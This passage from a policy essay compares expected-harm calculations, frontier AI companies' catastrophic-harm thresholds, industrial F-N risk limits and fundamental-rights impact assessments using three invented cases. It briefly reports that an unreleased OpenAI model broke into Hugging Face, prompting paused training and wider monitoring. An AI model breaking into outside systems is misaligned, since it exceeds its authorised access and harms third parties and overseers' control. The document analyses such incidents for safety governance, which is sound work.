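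In Case A, the assistant's small errors cost users $1.5 billion in total, which exceeds the $1 billion threshold. But the losses come from millions of separate conversations over a year, so they probably do not count as a single incident. One could argue that they would if a single faulty update caused them all in an afternoon. California's definition would still exclude them, because a wrong fare does not involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from human control. Some of the loss is also wasted time, which is not property.

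Case B, the benefits-fraud model, costs its victims $400 million and kills nobody. The total would pass $1 billion only if the model ruined more than 5,000 families. Even then, the model would probably be out of scope, because these frameworks and laws apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and a fraud detector doesn't have to be one.

The thresholds therefore reverse the ranking by expected harm, which put Case A first and Case C last. They do this without using Case C's probability. An attack is equally severe whether its chance of happening is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. SB 53 requires the risk to be "material" but doesn't quantify that word, and none of the company definitions gives a probability either.

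### What happens when a model crosses a line

A company considers probability later, when it decides what to do about a model. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to set two capability levels. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. The framework's table of thresholds also commits OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

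In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply this rule. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had also recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security rules, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. By September 1 OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

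The episode is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even when the change considerably disrupts its research. It also exposes a weakness, because OpenAI wrote the rule before working out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and was defining new security requirements when it already had a model that might be one. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published a replacement. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that it thinks should come before further frontier training runs. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

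A model that reaches either of Google's two levels needs an assessment of the risk left over after safeguards, but only a Critical Capability Level also requires a *safety case*, a reviewable argument that the company has reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. If a model reaches neither level, Google considers it acceptable for further development and release. Because Google does not define "significant" or "severe", an outsider cannot tell which term it would apply to a chemical attack that killed 300 people, and that classification decides whether the company has to write a safety case.

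The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was stricter than the current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it set capability levels and the protections required at each, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with one that separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

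Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report describes how a model could cause catastrophe, the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour, the protections in place, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of outside reviewers.

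The risk-benefit determination allows small effects to be added up across many people, which a threshold seems to avoid. A model may save hundreds of millions of users a little time each, and the policy does not rule out weighing the total against a small chance of catastrophe. But small harms to the same people are outside the policy's scope, so this calculation would include the benefit of every correct fare Case A's assistant gives and leave out the harm from the wrong ones. The policy has no rule against this, though Anthropic may well avoid it in practice and does consider such harms elsewhere.

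### Deaths, frequencies and individual limits in industrial safety

Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors faced a similar problem decades earlier, and they generally put a frequency next to the number of deaths. Their main tool is the *F-N curve*. The horizontal axis is N, a number of deaths, and the vertical axis is F, how often per year an accident kills N or more people. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, often of the form:

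F(N) = C / Nᵃ

C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how much stricter it gets as accidents get larger. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which builds in extra aversion to large accidents.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gave one well-known point for such a limit: the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure of 50 matches California's, perhaps by coincidence, but the British regulator attached a probability to it. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites used an exponent of 2, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more.

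The table extends both limits to larger accidents, using an exponent of 1 for the British one.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch limit, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2.5 trillion |

Case C has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 500 times the extended British limit and 250 million times the Dutch one. These margins are striking for a risk with an expected toll of only five deaths a year, although both limits were designed for industrial sites and not for a product that people use across a whole country.

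The Dutch exponent is hard to defend at this scale, because nobody could show that an attack has a probability below 1 in 2.5 trillion. An exponent of 2 also tolerates ten times as many expected deaths from accidents that kill ten people as from accidents that kill a hundred, because it allows the smaller accidents a hundred times as often. Supporters of extra aversion can answer that a very large accident does damage beyond the deaths, since it can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community or bring down a government. That is a good argument for counting those effects, but an assessor who has already included them in the loss should not count them again through the exponent.

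Industrial regulators also limit the risk to each individual, so that a plant cannot impose a large risk on a few neighbours just because the expected number of deaths is low. The Health and Safety Executive suggested a maximum annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It treated risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the plant's operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

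Nobody dies in Cases A and B, but the point scale allows a rough comparison, since a 1-in-10,000 risk of death equals an expected loss of 100 points. The averages for Case B come from the earlier example of an agency that deals with a million families, 100,000 of them from the minority.

| | Expected loss | Equivalent annual risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: each user | 1 point | 1 in 1 million |
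| Case B: average over all families | 40 points | 1 in 25,000 |
| Case B: average minority family | 300 points | About 1 in 3,300 |
| Case C: each person exposed | 0.1 points | 1 in 10 million |

Case B exceeds the limit for the public if the agency calculates the risk to minority families separately, but not if it averages the risk over everyone. Case A is right at the level the British regulator considered broadly acceptable, and Case C is well below it.

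An assessor who applied both kinds of limit would therefore stop Case C because of its size and Case B because of what it does to particular people, and leave Case A to ordinary product management. Many people would probably find this more sensible than either the expected-harm ranking or the companies' thresholds. The result depends on how much a family's ruin counts relative to a death. If it counts as a fiftieth of a death, as assumed here, or even a hundredth, minority families are over the limit, but at a two-hundredth they are not. The companies' definitions of severe and catastrophic harm include no such limit on the risk to an individual.

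### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies should adopt limits that combine likelihood and harm. It distinguishes a *capability threshold*, which specifies what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, from a *risk threshold*, which specifies directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

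An invented calculation for Case C illustrates the difference. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, that a model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and that safeguards stop 99.5% of the groups from getting this help. The added risk each year is then:

20 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the safeguards stop only 95% of the groups, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. If the number of groups also rises to 200, it becomes about 1 in 100. The model's capability is the same in all three cases, so testing it without safeguards would give the same result each time. With a risk threshold of 1 in 5,000, only the original case would be acceptable.

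Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled for this reason, but also much harder to apply reliably. A company can already test a model's biological knowledge, but it has no good way to count the groups planning an attack. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improve.

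This seems a reasonable compromise, but the companies have mostly skipped its first step. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google looks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Neither framework sets a maximum probability. Without one, outsiders can check whether a model crossed a capability threshold, but not whether the company set that threshold in the right place.

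Capability thresholds have also proved harder to measure than their supporters hoped. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. It no longer specifies in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks developers for a strong overall argument. This is more flexible, but Anthropic points out that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

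### Harms just below the line

Any cut-off treats similar harms differently. California's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, so an attack that kills 51 people counts and one that kills 50 does not. The single-incident condition makes the problem worse. A model that contributed to one 40-death attack every month would contribute to 480 deaths a year without ever meeting the definition. A model that contributed to one 60-death attack every hundred years would meet the numerical threshold, despite an average of only 0.6 deaths a year.

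Defenders of thresholds can reply that a legal duty has to start somewhere, and that a company needs to know in advance when it applies. A speed limit of 50 is useful even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. The single-incident condition also keeps the law limited to catastrophes, since without it a popular product could pass $1 billion in harm through millions of unrelated mistakes. These are good arguments for having a threshold, but they do not justify ignoring harm that falls just below it.

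The companies soften their thresholds somewhat. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels so that a model does not reach one unnoticed between assessments. Google's new tier for significant harm goes further by attaching duties to lesser harms, not only to lower capabilities. So far, this tier covers weapons and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), but not cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

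The Hugging Face break-in suggests that lesser harms also deserve attention because they can reveal the causes of a catastrophe before one happens. OpenAI's account of its response describes no damage close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the incident contributed to a slowdown in training, stronger isolation of research systems and much wider monitoring, and OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. A company that investigated only harms above the threshold would miss what such incidents can reveal.

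### Acceptable compared with what?

A threshold also leaves open whether a company should judge a model's risk in isolation or compared with the models already available. Google allows itself to consider whether another public model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case releasing one more may add little risk. This reasoning is often sound for a single release, since an attacker who can already get help elsewhere gains little from another source. But if ten companies all reason this way, together they keep the overall risk high, even though each is right that its own model makes almost no difference.

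Anthropic recognises this problem and sets itself extra requirements when it relies on such a comparison. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must explain in its Risk Report how competitors' models affected the decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These steps make the reasoning more visible, but they do not cap the total risk, which only a government or an agreement among developers could do.

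The company that profits from a release also decides whether its risk is acceptable, which is a conflict of interest. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can reject, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports. For now, it guarantees a full review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. The Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

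The companies generally respond to complaints about what their thresholds leave out by saying that other policies cover the rest. This is a fair answer for Case A, because the company that makes the assistant can fix it and has a commercial reason to. It is much less convincing for Case B. The public agency may have bought its fraud model from a small contractor or built it in-house, and then no frontier company's usage policy would apply. Even if the agency used a frontier model, the developer would not know which families the agency had accused, or whether anyone had checked the accusations before stopping their benefits.

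## Protecting each person's rights through impact assessment

The two methods so far give little priority to the families whom the benefits-fraud model ruins in Case B. A rights-based assessment starts with those families and whether anyone could justify the harm to them.

### Justifying a harm to the person who suffers it

Suppose the agency could prevent the false accusations by spending $500 million a year to have a caseworker check each accusation before stopping a family's benefits. The families lose $400 million, so an assessor who only added up losses would advise against the checks. If 40 million taxpayers shared the cost, skipping the checks would save each of them $12.50, and the agency would have to justify to a family the loss of its home by pointing to those savings.

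The case for rights is that the family has no reason to accept this. Each taxpayer can object to paying, but no taxpayer's objection is nearly as strong as the family's, and no one person bears the whole $500 million. Some philosophers have developed this view into a general theory of claims, in which small gains to other people do not cancel a person's claim just because many people gain.

Rights also protect groups that are easy to outvote. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the ruined families came from a minority that made up a tenth of the families the agency deals with. The model was therefore 27 times as likely to ruin a minority family as a family outside the minority. That ratio is central to a complaint of discrimination.

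A defender of aggregation can reply that the $500 million has other uses. If the agency would otherwise spend it on emergency housing, some people also stand to lose their homes without that money, and a rights-based assessor should count their claims too. But someone has to show that these people exist. A large total doesn't show this, since it may consist entirely of $12.50 savings.

### Absolute rights, qualified rights and proportionality

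European assessors usually work from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A few of the rights in it are *absolute*, including the bans on torture and slavery, and no benefit to other people can justify breaching them. Most are *qualified*, which means that a public authority may limit them if it has a good enough reason. Privacy and property are examples. Any limit must have a basis in law and must leave the core of the right intact. It must also pass a *proportionality* test, which courts usually divide into four steps:

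1. **Legitimate aim:** the authority is pursuing a goal that could justify limiting the right.
2. **Suitability:** the measure actually helps to achieve that goal.
3. **Necessity:** no less intrusive measure would achieve it about as well.
4. **Balance:** the benefit is important enough to justify what the affected people lose.

Preventing benefits fraud is a legitimate aim, and the model is suitable if it finds fraud better than the agency's ordinary checks do. The model probably fails on necessity, because the agency could use it and have a caseworker check the accusations. Cost is relevant at this step, and the agency could argue that $500 million is too much. It would then have to show at the last step that saving each taxpayer $12.50 outweighs a family's loss of its home.

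The order of the steps matters because a measure that fails any of the first three is unjustified, however large its benefits. Many small benefits can help the agency's case only at the last step, where they are usually called the public interest.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) ends its own procedure with a similar test. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that assessors describe the system, identify who is likely to be affected, and assess and reduce the effect on each relevant right. They then decide whether the remaining interference is necessary, and whether the risks are acceptable given the benefits and any way of reaching the same goal without AI. The sequence is sensible, but FRA does not specify whose benefits count or how to combine them. An assessor could follow every step and still conclude that millions of small savings outweigh the families'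 ruin.

### Violations and degrees of interference

Lawyers have traditionally treated a right as either respected or violated, while risk assessors work with likelihoods and degrees. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, try to combine these approaches. They place interferences on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violations, and argue that assessors can and should measure where each one falls. The usual measures of seriousness are an interference's intensity, consequences, and duration.

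Under the yes-or-no view, an organisation cannot excuse a violation by calling it small, but the view is little help in deciding what to fix first. A family whose benefits stop for two days and a family that loses its home may both have suffered a violation, and an agency that can help only one of them this week needs to know which violation is worse.

Malgieri and Santos also reject the opposite approach, measuring only damage. Suppose the model flags a family because of its ethnicity, and a caseworker clears the family before any payment stops. The family has lost no money and may never find out, so adding up losses would miss that the agency treated it worse because of its ethnicity.

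Some human rights scholars are reluctant to put numbers on rights. Malgieri and Santos cite van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, who warned that merging risks with rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. This worry is reasonable, but it applies more to adding up interferences with rights than to measuring them. An assessor can judge that losing a home is far worse than a two-day delay without accepting that enough delays would be equally bad.

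The two views also suit different stages. A court reviewing a past case has to decide whether a violation occurred, and FRA notes that providers and deployers cannot make that decision themselves. An assessor does not yet know what will happen, so they have to compare possible interferences by degree.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

The most influential method for comparing them comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should identify the ways in which their business could harm human rights, reduce those harms, track the results and report on them. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should begin with the most severe impacts, judged by three factors:

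- **Scale** is how grave the impact is for the people affected. It does not mean how many of them there are.
- **Scope** is the number of people affected.
- **Irremediability** is how hard it would be to restore those people to a situation at least as good as before.

"Severity" in the UN scheme therefore includes both the number of victims and how bad the harm is for each of them. But the UN provides no formula for combining the three factors and does not require an impact to rate highly on all of them. A harm can count as severe because of its gravity alone, even if it affects only a few people.

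A rights impact assessment gives severity priority over likelihood. In ordinary business planning, a company multiplies the two and may rank a fatal but improbable accident below a frequent nuisance. That can make sense when the company bears both losses, but it makes less sense when somebody else would die, possibly without having had a say in the decision. UN guidance allows companies to consider likelihood when setting priorities in some circumstances, but a low probability alone does not excuse a company from dealing with a severe impact.

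The ranking also only sets the order in which a company addresses impacts, and the company is still expected to address the less severe ones later. By contrast, an AI company's safety framework may never cover a harm that falls below the company's severity threshold.

Putting severity first gives an assessor no obvious place to stop. Almost any capable general-purpose model could conceivably contribute to a death, and an assessor who ignored probability would have to rank that possibility above every certain but lesser harm. The assessor therefore has to judge early which risks are realistic, even without multiplying severity by probability.

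### HUDERIA, Canada's questionnaire and Mantelero's model

In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people affected, an assessment of the risks, and a plan to reduce them. The assessor considers scale, scope and reversibility, much as in the UN scheme, and also probability. Scope includes the number of people affected. HUDERIA has no formula that makes a low score for scope offset a high one for scale, so a grave harm to a few people can still come first. But without a formula, two careful assessors may reach different conclusions.

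Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is more mechanical. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. Each answer earns points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above 75%. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score, which is enough to move a system scoring 80% from Level IV to Level III.

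The Canadian government describes the four levels by how serious, reversible and lasting a decision's effects are. None of these descriptions depends on the number of people affected, so they suit Case B well. The questionnaire's scoring is more of a problem because it also counts factors such as the project's design and data. Suppose a questionnaire had 100 points, of which 20 concerned the decision's effects on people. A system with the worst possible effects and no other risk factors would score 20% and land at Level I, although the descriptions place irreversible harm at Level IV. The real questionnaire distributes its points differently, but any total that combines effects with other factors can understate a grave harm.

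*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) builds on the human rights assessments that companies already carry out in other industries. Its model assesses each right separately. The assessor rates severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it, and likelihood from the probability of harm and the *exposure* (how much of the relevant population is at risk). Tables combine these ratings into a result for each right. The results are not added into an overall total, so a good result for privacy cannot offset a bad one for discrimination.

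The number of people affected counts toward exposure, so it affects likelihood but not severity. This can put small groups at a disadvantage. The ruined families in Case B are 0.2% of all the families the agency deals with, but 1.5% of the minority families and 100% of those falsely accused. An assessor who chose all the families as the population would record a very low exposure, which could lower the final rating for the ruined families. The choice of population therefore needs as much scrutiny as the ratings.

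### How FRIAct averages a grave harm

The clearest example of averaging comes from Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*. Their method, FRIAct, combines a questionnaire about the system with a matrix that scores up to 50 Charter rights one at a time. *Intensity*, *effort of remediation* and *likelihood* each get a score from 1 to 10. Before the system goes into use, the calculation for each right is:

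Severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) / 2

Impact = severity × likelihood

Final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result + 0.7 × impact

The questionnaire's final score is a percentage. A system passes if it scores below 50%, needs further safeguards or monitoring from 50% up to 75%, and cannot go ahead as planned at 75% or more. Cosentini and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and cut-offs are arbitrary starting points.

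They try the method on LoanLens, an invented system that helps a bank's staff decide on personal loans. They give a wrongful refusal the maximum intensity of 10 because they consider it a very serious harm to dignity. But they set the effort of remediation at 2 and the likelihood at 1 because staff can override the system. Severity falls to 6, the impact is also 6, and with a questionnaire result of 31% the final score is 13.5, so LoanLens passes easily.

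It would pass even if wrongful refusals were very common. With the other figures unchanged, a likelihood of 9, which FRIAct classes as "almost certain", gives a final score of 47.1. The score is low enough to pass largely because the low effort of remediation offsets the intensity, which the assessors put at the maximum.

The questionnaire averages scores in the same way. After deployment, LoanLens scores 10, the worst possible, for ownership and control, but its average across all seven sections is only 4.1. FRIAct partly protects against this by requiring assessors to describe in detail any section that scores 7.5 or more. It also stops the assessment if, for example, nobody can override the system's decisions. A stop works better than a weight because good answers elsewhere cannot offset it.

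The likelihood of 1 is also hard to believe. The bank requires its credit model to be only 80% accurate, so one classification in five could be wrong, and it relies entirely on staff to catch the errors. FRA warns that people tend to rely too heavily on a system's output, and that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard.

Cosentini and colleagues score nine rights for LoanLens, including those of older people and people with disabilities. They do not score privacy, data protection, the general right to non-discrimination or the right to an effective remedy, although FRA would have every assessor consider all four. They name foreigners and women among the groups that bias could harm, but the matrix has no row that directly accounts for that bias.

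FRIAct has no separate score for the number of people affected. Cosentini and colleagues list population exposure among the matrix's indicators in their introduction, but the formulas do not include it. An assessor can account for it only loosely, through the description of "severe" intensity, which mentions "broad-scale harm".

### Applying the UN factors to a model's headlines

These methods assess a system in use, but in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) apply the UN factors to the text a model produces. They chose news headlines because newsrooms already use language models to write them and many readers see only the headline. Their test concerned Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets.

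Raman and colleagues collected articles from 14 news outlets, including *The Haitian Times*, and had five models write headlines for them. They started from 12 versions of the instruction, some of which specified a neutral or factual style. They then measured risks to access to information by checking whether a headline corrected the claim, and risks to freedom of thought by checking whether its political slant was stronger than the original's or different from it.

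Overall, 53.3% of the headlines said explicitly that the claim was false, 28.2% cast doubt on it less directly, and 18.5% did not correct it. The uncorrected share ranged from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for LLaMA 4 Maverick. The models changed the political slant much less often, significantly strengthening it in 3.0% of cases and reversing it in 0.2%.

Raman and colleagues define scope as the number of people affected, as the UN does, but they measure how often the uncorrected headlines mention the targeted group. This measure does pick up harm concentrated on a minority, which a count of readers would miss, but a headline read by ten million people would count the same as one read by a hundred.

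The rate of ethnic references among uncorrected headlines can also mislead. Claude's was the highest, at 72.8%, and Raman and colleagues conclude that this increases the scope of the risk. But Claude left few headlines uncorrected, so only about 10% of all its headlines both went uncorrected and referred to ethnicity. For LLaMA the figure must be at least 12.9%, because no model's rate of ethnic references was below 51.9%. A Haitian reader would have seen such headlines less often with Claude than with LLaMA.

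The differences between models are also uncertain because of how the headlines were labelled. Two researchers labelled 120 headlines by hand and agreed closely, but the team labelled the full set by keyword, and the keywords matched the human labels only 78.6% of the time. The study covers only one news story, and newer models have since replaced all five it tested. It is better evidence that researchers can test for risks to particular rights than that one model is safer than another.

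Raman and colleagues ultimately rate the risk to access to information as medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood. They rate the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high. This is surprising given how rarely the slant changed, though they also count the models' more frequent references to ethnicity. They do not measure remediability because it depends on the newsroom, not the model. An editor can fix a headline before publication, but readers who see a false one on social media may never see the correction.

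### What assessors actually do

All of these methods assume that somebody is looking for effects on rights. FRA conducted 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also tested for bias.

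Few interviewees thought about the rights most specific to their own field. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In public benefits, nobody mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, the most obvious right at stake in Case B.

The individual interviews suggest how a serious risk can go unnoticed. The developer of a system that identifies asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later accepted that the results might influence decisions. An expert said that if the system fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume the applicant is lying. A school using AI to assess children's reading sent parents a letter describing the analyses as "completely objective". An employer that measured bias by age and gender became more aware of the problem but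 made no changes.

The sample is small, and the interviews took place before most of the AI Act's duties applied, so some of these organisations may do better now. Several organisations wanted a template or a checklist. That would help an assessor who has forgotten a right, but it would help less if the organisation doesn't want to find a problem. One developer told FRA that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines. This is a good reason for outside oversight, which FRA also recommends.

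### Scoring the three cases

The table shows how the three cases rate on the UN factors and the FRIAct score for each. Cosentini and colleagues designed FRIAct for high-risk systems under the AI Act, so applying it to Cases A and C goes beyond its intended use. The scores assume a questionnaire result of 50% for every case. Intensity and effort of remediation are both 1 in Case A and both 10 in Case C. In Case B, intensity is 10 and effort of remediation is 8.

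| | Case A: assistant's errors | Case B: benefits-fraud model | Case C: added chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (gravity) | Very low | High | Highest |
| Scope (numbers) | 150 million users | 2,000 families | 50,000 people |
| Irremediability | Low | High | Total |
| FRIAct score, using each person's likelihood of harm | 22 | 21.3 | 22 |
| FRIAct score, using the likelihood that anyone is harmed | 22 | 78 | 22 |

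Case B stands out under the UN factors and the proportionality test because the harm is grave, hard to reverse and concentrated on a minority, and the agency could avoid it by checking the accusations. Several rights are at stake, including the rights to social assistance, non-discrimination and an effective remedy.

FRIAct's result for the same case depends on what "likelihood" means. FRIAct defines it as the probability that the system will produce an error that affects rights, which could mean an error affecting a particular family or an error affecting any family at all. Each family has only a 0.2% chance of ruin, so the first reading suggests a likelihood of 1 and a score low enough to pass easily. But the model is certain to ruin some families, so the second reading suggests a likelihood of 10 and a score high enough to stop the project. The second reading is surely better for a rights-based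 method, since every family has a claim and the agency knows that it will fail some of them.

Case A may not involve a rights violation. A wrong fare does not normally interfere with anyone's fundamental rights, and 150 million such errors do not add up to a violation. *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) screens for this with a human rights checklist before the detailed assessment. The answer would change if the assistant leaked personal data or gave worse advice to people with disabilities. Otherwise, the assessment leaves out the $1.5 billion of losses, and anyone who thinks they deserve some attention needs another method.

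Case C could come first or last. It has the worst scale and irremediability of the three, and its scope is large, so an assessor who puts severity before likelihood would address it first. FRIAct scores it the same as Case A because a 1-to-10 scale is too narrow to reflect the differences between them. On that scale, death counts as only ten times as bad as losing $10, and certainty as only ten times as likely as a 1-in-10,000 chance.

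Human rights law doesn't settle the matter either. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that police must act when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million to each of 50 million people falls far short of that test. But in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court found a violation of the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living nearby. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. Governments can therefore have a duty to control dangerous activities without knowing who will die. It is unclear how probable a disaster must be before that duty covers an AI model, and an assessor would still need the kind of probability estimate that made expected harm so uncertain.

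### When rights conflict

Protecting one right often means limiting another. The agency in Case B needs to know which families belong to the minority to find out whether its model discriminates, but collecting data on ethnicity interferes with those families' privacy. People FRA interviewed about employment and public benefits described this difficulty, and one interviewee found that removing bias against one group could affect others.

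*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes resolving such conflicts through proportionality. The assessor describes how the system will be used, identifies the rights and legal duties involved, and decides which should take priority in that setting. The assessor can revise this decision if new facts appear. In Case B, non-discrimination would probably take priority if the agency used the ethnic data only for testing and kept it away from caseworkers. The answer might change if the data leaked or the agency could test for bias without it.

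This is more careful than assigning each right a fixed weight, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Ferrigno and colleagues recognise that fundamental rights can be interpreted in different ways, and that companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared to apply them.

These judgements can reintroduce aggregation. Mantelero describes the AI Act's general approach as accepting some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of innovation. Those benefits may include life-saving medical treatments, to which patients have a serious claim, or a few minutes saved for each of millions of people. An assessor who groups both together as "benefits" can end up accepting the same trade that the families in Case B had reason to reject.

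Still, some counting seems unavoidable. The agency might have two faulty models, one ruining 200 families a year and the other 2,000, and be able to fix only one this year. Because every family would have the same claim to protection, comparing them one by one would give the agency no reason to fix one model rather than the other. Yet almost everyone would tell it to fix the second. The UN's scope factor supports that choice, but only because it uses the number of people affected to choose between equally serious harms.

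## Letting numbers count only among comparable harms

Many people who would fix the worse of the agency's two models first would still deny that 150 million wrong fares outweigh one ruined family. *Limited aggregation* is an attempt to hold both views by letting numbers count only among harms of roughly similar severity. It came out of a dispute about whether numbers matter at all.

### Taurek's coin and Scanlon's transmitter room

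Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the numbers should not count. He imagines owning a drug that six strangers need to survive. One, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance. He would also toss a coin to choose between saving one person and saving fifty.

Taurek first argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek then reasons that if David may keep the drug for himself, another owner may give it to him, so nobody has a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. He also denies that anyone suffers the total. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, because many people's minor headaches never add up to one person's migraine.

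The weak point is the step from David to the other owner. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) applies Taurek's reasoning to a choice between saving one stranger's arm and another stranger's life. If the first stranger may save his own arm, and everyone else has the same duty as he does, then nobody has to save the life. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but most people would not. They can answer that people may favour themselves to some extent, but a bystander with nothing at stake has no such excuse. This applies even more strongly to a public agency. Taurek also sets aside special obligations, such as an army doctor's duty to soldiers, and an agency plausibly has similar obligations to the families it serves.

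T. M. Scanlon shared Taurek's focus on individuals but thought the number of people affected could sometimes matter. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he defended *contractualism*, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Each objection has to be based on a single person's situation, so nobody can object on the basis of the combined harm to a group. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, with his hand crushed and painful electric shocks running through him. Rescuers can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Otherwise he must wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they must free him immediately, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

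When the harms are equal, Scanlon lets an extra person break the tie. If rescuers who could save either one person or two gave both options the same weight, the additional person could object that his life had made no difference. This explains why the agency should fix the worse of its two models. But the tie-breaker applies only between equal harms, so on its own it would require rescuers to save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis. Scanlon suggested that some harms less serious than death might still be relevant to it, but he did not develop the idea.

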